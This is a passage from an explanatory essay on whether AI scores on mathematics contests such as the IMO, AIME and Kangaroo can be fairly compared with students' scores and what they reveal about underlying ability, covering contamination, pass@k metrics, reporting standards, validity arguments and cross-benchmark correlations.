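Researchers can also change the items to test whether a model has memorised the answers. If the PISA question about Helen's bicycle trip had distances of 5 km to the river and 4 km home, with the times unchanged, the answer would be 36 km/h, and a model that had memorised the original answer of 28 km/h would get it wrong. Strohmaier and colleagues wrote 20 parallel problems, and o3's success on them was evidence against this kind of memorisation. Balunovic and colleagues object that altered problems rely on the same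 reasoning as the originals. A model that had learned from the published solution to divide total distance by total time would solve both versions.

A lower score on altered items doesn't prove memorisation either, because the new version may be harder. Larger numbers lead to more slips, and an unfamiliar setting can be confusing, as the word "comoving" was for GPT-5.2. Giving both versions to students who have seen neither would separate the two explanations. If students find the versions equally hard and a model does much worse on the altered one, prior exposure is the more likely cause.

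One reply to concerns about prior exposure is that students also practise on past papers. Kangaroo organisers give some out free, and serious contestants may work through many years of them. The contests are meant to encourage learning from old problems, so it would be odd to call it cheating only when a model does it.

Training a model on older papers does not make the comparison with students unfair, because students can practise on those papers too. A student who has practised on the papers up to 2023 still faces new problems in the 2024 paper. For a fair comparison, a model trained on the same old papers should take the 2024 paper before it can enter the training data. The organisers would not accept a result from a student who had practised on the 2024 paper itself. The similar versions of the eight AIME problems that were online do not make the comparison unfair either, since contestants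 could have found them as well.

Even so, a model may have trained on nearly every published contest problem, in several languages and with solutions, while a student has time for a few hundred or perhaps a few thousand. This difference doesn't invalidate the model's score on a new exam, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how well the model would handle a kind of problem that nobody has published.

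### Time limits, tools and repeated attempts

Time limits are hard to match because a student's minutes have no obvious equivalent for a model. Computing cost is one possible measure, but it can vary widely between models with similar scores. Balunovic and colleagues found that, across four contests, GPT-5 got 91.3% of answers right at an average cost of $4.83 per contest, and Grok 4 Fast got 90.6% right at $0.18. Time limits can also lower the human baseline, as they probably did for the olympiad medallist whose only errors on the MATH dataset were arithmetic slips.

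Access to tools is easier to match. In the Thai study neither side had any tools, whereas in the Reading trial the students could use the internet and GPT-4 had only its training. Balunovic and colleagues let models run code up to 20 times per problem on Project Euler, a website of mathematics problems that usually require programming. A fair baseline for those problems would come from students who also had a computer.

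When a model attempts each question several times, its score depends on how the attempts are combined. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* ran each problem 16 times and reported both avg@16 and pass@16. Avg@16 is the share of all answers that are correct. It estimates how the model would do in a single sitting, so it can be compared with a student's score. Pass@16 counts a problem as solved if any of the 16 answers is correct. On this measure, a model with an independent 30% chance of success on each attempt would score 1 − 0.7^16, or 99.7%, and random guessing on five-option multiple-choice questions would score 97%. Students don't get 16 attempts with someone else selecting the correct answer, so pass@16 should never be compared with a student baseline.

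A model can also choose among its own attempts without seeing the correct answer. On the proof problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Balunovic and colleagues had each model write 32 proofs per problem and judge them against each other in a knockout tournament. Only the winning proof went to the human markers. GPT-5 earned 38% of the points this way. After a brief look at some of the unselected proofs, one marker gave a rough estimate that models would have scored below 10% without the selection.

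Choosing the best of 32 proofs is closer than pass@16 to how a student works, since a contestant can also write several drafts and hand in the best. The comparison with students seems fair for claims about what the model can do with that much computing, but misleading for claims about what a user would get from a single reply.

### What reports disclose

Readers can judge these differences only if researchers report them, and many don't. *HumanVQA* audited 101 benchmark reports and found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one report mentioned a time limit for the people it tested, and only one gave the screen resolution. The other human studies may have been careful, but their reports don't give enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

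*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, sets two levels of detail:

| | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People in the baseline | Number and qualifications | Recruitment, including likely sampling bias |
| Their results | Summary statistics | Statistical uncertainty, and important differences from the model's test |
| Their conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, and time actually spent on a typical question |
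| The model's conditions | Prompting, tools, and how testers sampled its answers | Detailed methods, including sampling settings and limits on time or text |

Under the standard, a report without a human baseline must explain why and give another way to interpret the model's score. A report can meet all the requirements and still describe a poor test, because the standard covers only the quality of reporting. Its developers wrote it for a field where the comparison group is usually a few paid experts, but they expect much of it to apply elsewhere.

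Student records only partly fit the standard. Researchers who reuse a contest's results can report the time limit and the prizes, but they usually can't find out how long students spent on each question. The standard's checklist also has no separate entry for blank answers or for whether the model could have seen the questions in training. For a school test, a useful report would add the contest's rule on wrong answers, the number of blank answers to each question, and the release dates of the test and the model.

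## Whether a competition score shows an underlying ability

Suppose a model takes a new contest paper on the same day and under the same rules as the students, and outscores nearly all of them. The result covers a few dozen questions at most. That the model is good at mathematics is a much broader claim, and the evidence usually used to support such a claim comes from studies of people.

### From answers to ability

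The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats a conclusion drawn from a test score as a series of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, lists four. Scoring turns the test taker's performance into a number. Generalisation takes that number as a sign of how the person performs in the test setting as a whole, and extrapolation takes it as a sign of real-world performance. Implications are the decisions that follow. On this account, people validate an interpretation of the scores, not the test itself, and a more ambitious interpretation needs more support. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* makes a similar point with the example of a candidate who saw the paper the night before. The examiners disqualify that candidate whatever the score, because the score no longer supports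 the usual conclusions.

A claim about an underlying ability adds a step between generalisation and extrapolation. The table shows the steps for a model that solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which national teams of school students write proofs.

| Inference | Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| From answers to a score | The model earned 35 of 42 points | The markers applied the official standard |
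| From the score to similar items | It would do about as well on another IMO paper | Six problems are a fair sample of what the contest sets |
| From similar items to the construct | It is good at mathematical problem solving | It solved the problems by using that ability |
| From the construct to performance elsewhere | It could do research in mathematics | Research needs little else that the model lacks |

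Scoring answers and generalising from them to similar problems require few assumptions about the test taker's mind. Six problems, for example, are a small sample whether the test taker is a model or a student. But claims about problem-solving or research ability depend on facts about people that examiners rarely have to state.

A human contestant can't remember the solutions to hundreds of thousands of problems, so a correct proof on a new exam is good evidence that the contestant worked it out. People also learn mathematics in roughly the same order, so nobody needs to test whether an IMO contestant can add fractions or read a simple diagram.

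People also bring general knowledge to every task, whether or not the test covers it. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* compares a driver who watches for pedestrians with a program trained to recognise them. The driver can't set aside what they know about how pedestrians behave, while the program may tell pedestrians from street signs without knowing what the signs say. A short driving test can work for people because they have this other knowledge, which the program may lack.

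A model may also earn points in ways that most students cannot. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* discusses approximate retrieval, in which a model adapts something similar from its training data, and shortcut learning, in which it uses an accidental clue. One system for classifying photographs of skin cancer relied partly on whether a photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared less often in photographs of harmless tumours. Although its score on those photographs was accurate, it was wrong to conclude that the system could recognise cancer.

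### The sceptical case

Roschelle, who objected that the evidence for exams comes only from humans, illustrates the problem with a housepainter he once met. The man had learned physics from encyclopedias and could discuss much of it, but he soon reached the limits of his understanding. Physicists can trace an answer back to the principles behind it. Roschelle thinks that language models resemble the housepainter and that standardised tests use too narrow a range of formats to reveal the difference. His argument is more convincing for multiple-choice exams than for the IMO, where contestants have to write out every step from the assumptions to the result.

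The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that any two bar exam questions are in a sense more alike than either is like a lawyer's work. A model trained on a huge number of similar questions may therefore answer new ones with shallow reasoning. They also argue that professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge, which language models are especially good at, because practical skills are harder to test in a standardised way. If they are right, GPT-4's score could be a poor guide to legal work even if it accurately predicts results on other bar exams.

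GPT-4's bar exam results fit this argument, because it ranked much lower on the written part than on the multiple-choice part. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez points out that essay writing is closer to lawyers' daily work. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer researchers to test models on real professional tasks and study how professionals work with them.

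Riemer and Peter go further in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (University of Sydney, 2026), arguing that a test given to AI measures only performance on the test itself. Their example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Its makers rejected any question that leading models could already answer. The top score rose from about 8% early on to 38.3% by January 2026. They take the rise to mean that models had become better at the kinds of questions in the exam, not that they were closer to human intelligence.

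A rising score on one exam can't show whether models have become more capable in general, because scores would also rise if developers had trained the models narrowly for that exam. Only results on other tasks can distinguish between the two explanations.

### When a low score misleads

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, warns against the opposite mistake, which is to conclude from poor performance that an ability is missing. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when it has to show that knowledge. English speakers who know the grammar still lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory. Babies drop their toys, but this may reflect poor motor control rather than ignorance of gravity, since they look longer at an object that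 floats without support than at one that rests on a surface.

Allowing for such limits sometimes confirms a difference in ability. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. Firestone considers this better evidence of a missing ability than a chimpanzee's failure to speak.

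Balunovic and colleagues found that Grok 4 averaged 90.4% on four contests that ask only for a final answer, but earned 5 of 42 points on the proofs of the 2025 IMO. Many of its proof responses were extremely short, often giving an answer with no explanation, and the markers could not give credit for reasoning it didn't write down. The low score is therefore strong evidence that Grok 4 wouldn't produce good proofs under that prompt, but weaker evidence that it lacked the ability to.

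*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) also applies the distinction between performance and competence to language models. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* adds that critics examine the machine's performance closely but rarely do the same for the human performance they compare it with. It calls scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". Nobody took the olympiad medallist's arithmetic slips on the MATH problems as a sign of missing foundations, and a fair judge would be equally careful in interpreting a model's slips.

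These replies don't answer Roschelle's objection or make a high score more trustworthy, so researchers still need to collect evidence that the scores are valid for models. Stanford's AIMS laboratory has published item-level responses from 104 test takers to 1,734 items on Balunovic and colleagues' MathArena platform. Researchers can use such data to check which items separate strong models from weak ones, but they would still need an outside measure of mathematical ability to compare the scores with.

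### What olympiad scores predict for people

For people, a career can serve as that outside measure. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part in the IMO between 1981 and 2000, using the last contest for anyone who competed more than once. They matched the contestants with a database of mathematics PhDs and with publication and citation records up to 2015.

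About 22% of the contestants had earned a PhD in mathematics. The average score was 16 points out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Comparing people from the same country and the same year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point went with these differences:

| Outcome | Difference per extra point |
|---|---|
| PhD in mathematics | 1 percentage point more likely |
| Mathematics publications | 2.6% more |
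| Citations | 4.3% more |
| Invitation to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 0.1 percentage points more likely |
| Fields Medal | 0.03 percentage points more likely |

Points on the harder problems predicted later achievements better than points on the easier ones. The study also found that IMO gold medallists who earned a PhD were 50 times as likely as other PhD graduates from top-ten departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. That figure is imprecise because only about nine of the contestants (roughly 0.2%) won the medal.

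IMO scores are clearly linked to earning a PhD across contestants as a group, but they only weakly predict whether any one contestant will earn one. Contestants who score one standard deviation (11 points) higher are 11 percentage points more likely to earn a PhD. Since 22% of contestants earn one, the standard deviation of this yes-or-no outcome is √(0.22 × 0.78), or 0.41. The implied correlation is about 0.11/0.41, or 0.27. Many high scorers chose other careers, and Agarwal and Gaule stress that nobody needs a high IMO score to become a successful mathematician.

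A high score might also cause later success, by raising a student's confidence or helping them get into a better university. To test this, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) compared contestants who narrowly won a medal with those who narrowly missed one, in their *Online Appendix*. An earlier draft of the study, Gaulé (2018), concluded that the correlation reflected talent rather than an effect of early success on later success. Talent here means problem-solving capacity as a teenager, which may come from practice as well as innate ability.

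Contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics PhD than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. Each additional point scored was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning the PhD, so the gap matches a difference of about 16 points in score, more than a third of the contest's total. Contestants from low-income countries also published less. Agarwal and Gaule report a 34% difference, but that figure is a regression coefficient on a logarithmic scale (−0.337), which converts to about 29%.

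Agarwal and Gaule could not identify why contestants from poorer countries later produced less research than others with the same score. Universities in poorer countries may offer less support, and graduates may need better-paid work. Contestants there may also have trained harder for the contest, in which case the same score would reflect less underlying ability. If the same score can predict different amounts of research for different teenagers, a coefficient estimated on teenagers can't predict the research of a language model, which differs from them far more than they differ from each other.

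### From the AIME to perfect olympiad scores

Models improved quickly at contests. On the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, models released before September 2024, such as GPT-4o, got less than 10% of answers right. A year later, all 12 models on the main leaderboard of Balunovic and colleagues beat the 66.8% reported for the top 1% of human contestants. Ten of the 12 also beat the top 1% on the AIME.

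The IMO is harder, and it requires proofs. Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems in 2024, enough for a silver medal. They took two to three days of computation, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, while students have 4.5 hours for each of the two sessions. In 2025, new experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems. Both scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold, as *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* notes. Five students got full marks. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered and that the IMO certified its results; OpenAI ran its own evaluation.

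Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that these medals revealed little new ability because of the particular problems that happened to come up. The table gives each problem's difficulty, as rated by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 50 is brutally hard. It also shows the average points (out of 7) that three publicly available models earned in tests by Balunovic and colleagues.

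| Problem | Difficulty rating | Google's and OpenAI's experimental models | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Solved | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 20 | Solved | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 25 | Solved | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 15 | Solved | 5.3 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 15 | Solved | 6.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 50 | Not solved | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The IMO usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 paper had only one. It was rated 50, and the other five problems were rated 25 or below. Any model that could solve problems rated up to 25 but not the one rated 50 would have scored 35 points, so that score could not show where between those ratings a model's limit lay. Google's specialised AlphaProof system had already solved an IMO problem rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that a version of Gemini had solved a US olympiad problem rated 30. On the 2025 paper,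 the new models could match or beat those results only by solving the problem rated 50.

Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. The experimental models had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap. This reliability matters beyond mathematics because no program can check a proof written in ordinary language, or much other work.

The proofs also show why equal scores need not mean equal abilities. Problem 1 involves lines drawn through a triangular arrangement of points. A person can see that one line must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution covers this reduction in a sentence, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI suspects that they lacked the spatial intuition that makes this the easiest problem for humans. An algebraic proof rightly earns the same 7 points. But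 a student who solved problem 1 would probably find other visual puzzles easy, and the models' solutions give no reason to expect the same of them.

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, Xiaohongshu says that no language model had done this before under the official judging process. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) places a perfect score of 42 at 100%, but because of the ties, that score beats 98.9% of the contestants.

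Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports a test of eight models on the 2026 problems, with the proofs marked blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, scored 30 points, one more than the cutoff for gold. Its run cost 12 cents, about 1/140 of the cost of Claude Fable 5's. This is a single run reported by a company that sells AI coding tools, but it suggests that a gold medal is no longer much help in identifying the strongest models.

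### Whether contest scores ranked models in advance

Balunovic and colleagues found that models that do well on one of three math contests usually do well on the other two. Model rankings on the AIME, the Harvard-MIT tournament and a contest at Carnegie Mellon University all had Spearman correlations above 0.8 with each other. This is evidence against Roschelle's expectation that human tests would do little to separate better algorithms from worse ones.

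The agreement is weaker among the best models. For the 12 on the main leaderboard, the published scores correlate at 0.63 between the AIME and the Harvard-MIT tournament, 0.59 between the AIME and the Carnegie Mellon contest, and 0.71 between the other two. GLM 4.5 came second on the AIME and ninth at Carnegie Mellon. Some of this disagreement is noise, since each contest has only 30 or 40 problems. But a correlation over a wide range of models comes largely from the easy distinctions between weak and strong ones, so it is less useful to a buyer choosing among the top few.

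These contests also resemble each other. Project Euler, with its programming problems, is somewhat further away. Five models have results on both Project Euler and the four answer-only contests:

| Model | Four answer-only contests | Project Euler |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.3% | 55.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90.6% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4 | 90.4% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 16.3% |

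The models ranked in nearly the same order on the contests as on Project Euler, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but there were only five models and two of them are closely related. The contest scores predicted the size of the gaps between models poorly. Gemini was 12 points behind GPT-5 on the contests and more than 40 points behind on Project Euler.

On the 2025 IMO, Gemini beat Grok 4 by 13.3 points to 5.0, although Grok 4 had been 11 percentage points ahead on final answers. GPT-5 was first on both, but it earned too few IMO points for a bronze medal and solved just under 20% of the problems that MathArena later took from recent research papers. By 2025, a score above 90% on final answers did not predict good proofs or success on research-level questions.

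In 2026, AI systems began to settle famous open problems. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to optimisation problems. Proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, followed in November.

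AI can do more than reproduce familiar exam answers, since the problems had no published solutions for a model to remember. Anyone who took the olympiad medals of 2024 and 2025 as a sign that research mathematics would follow was right, and it happened sooner than most people expected.

The theorems don't show that the contest scores were good predictors. Nearly every measure of AI was rising in those years, so a rising contest score would have come before the theorems even if the two were barely related. Epoch AI's argument also still holds, because it was about how much the 2025 problems could reveal, not how much the models could do. A test with an upper limit can give the same score to two models even if one is more capable.

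A fairer test is whether contest scores predicted which systems later succeeded. There is little public evidence, and it doesn't favour the scores. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average of the 12 models on the 2025 leaderboard, yet in November 2026 Anthropic released its proof of VP ≠ VNP on the same day as OpenAI. A different model produced Anthropic's proof, after more than a year of further development, so this is weak evidence about contest scores themselves, but it does show that judging a company's research prospects by them is risky.

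Contest scores and research successes also measure different things. A contest score is an average over problems chosen by someone else, usually with one submission for each. A research team can pick its problem, run many agents on it for weeks and publish only what works. If a system has a 1% chance of finding a proof in one independent attempt, it would average 1% on such problems in a contest, but 300 attempts at one problem would give it a 95% chance of finding at least one proof, provided that someone or something can recognise a correct proof.

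Researchers could settle the question by recording the contest scores of a group of models from the same few months, then giving them all the same unpublished research problems and computing budget. If the models ranked in the same order on both, contest scores would predict research performance for models, as Agarwal and Gaule found they do for people.

### General factors across benchmarks

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a general factor, a single quantity calculated to explain as much of the correlation between the tests as possible. If models had one too, we could use a model's mathematics score to help predict its abilities in law or reading.

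In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac looked for an underlying ability in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They found that the test scores correlated positively and shared a general factor. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) tended to score higher on this factor. As in other leaderboard studies, many of the models were variants of one another.

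Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023). They found that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, described the results better than one. The two findings are compatible because distinct abilities can still rise together, as height and weight do in growing children. Both studies cover models that are now old, and neither shows whether the same factors describe the models that prove theorems.

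A factor's meaning also depends on the tests used to derive it. If most of them require short factual answers, the factor will mostly reflect skill at giving such answers, whatever it is called.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues define 18 scales for what a test item demands, such as particular kinds of reasoning or knowledge, and rate each item on all of them. They describe a model by how its success falls as each demand increases, rather than inferring its abilities from correlations. They can then predict the model's results on a new test from the demands of that test's items. In experiments with 15 models, these predictions were better than those of other methods, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

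With this approach, researchers could test the claim that professional exams overweight knowledge by rating bar exam questions and a sample of real legal tasks on the same scales and comparing the profiles. The ratings would also give more information than a grade label, which doesn't show how much a puzzle depends on its picture. But they have to capture whatever makes an item hard for a model, and a rater would be unlikely to guess that the word "comoving" might make GPT-5.2 fail a question.

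### Many models and one model

Suppose that contest scores correlate at 0.81 with the quality of legal advice across a hundred models, and that each correlates at 0.9 with release date. The correlation that remains after allowing for release date is

(0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9) / √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.9²)) = 0

In this invented case, newer models are better at both tasks, but among models of the same age, a high contest score does not indicate good legal advice. Developers add data, computing power and training for many skills at once, which may explain much of the correlation between benchmarks. A correlation that disappears among models of the same age can still help in guessing how good next year's models will be, but not in choosing between two models released in the same month.

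Even a correlation that isn't due to age allows exceptions. If two tests correlate at 0.8 and the scores follow a bell curve, a model one standard deviation above average on the first should be about 0.8 standard deviations above average on the second. The 95% range for that prediction runs from 0.4 below average to 2.0 above, because the prediction error has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. Grok 4's proofs are the kind of exception this range allows.

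Correlations can miss a weakness that all the models share. If every model failed on puzzles that depend on a picture, as many did on young children's papers, their scores on those puzzles would hardly vary, and scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. A factor analysis of the remaining tests could then produce a strong general factor without revealing the failure.

A correlation across test takers can also reverse within a single test taker. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up usually makes more. Similarly, models with better contest answers may tend to write better proofs, while extra training on contest answers may make a particular model's proofs worse. Balunovic and colleagues saw signs of this in earlier tests, where some models put a box around an entire proof, as they would around a final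 answer, or assumed that every reply had to be a number.
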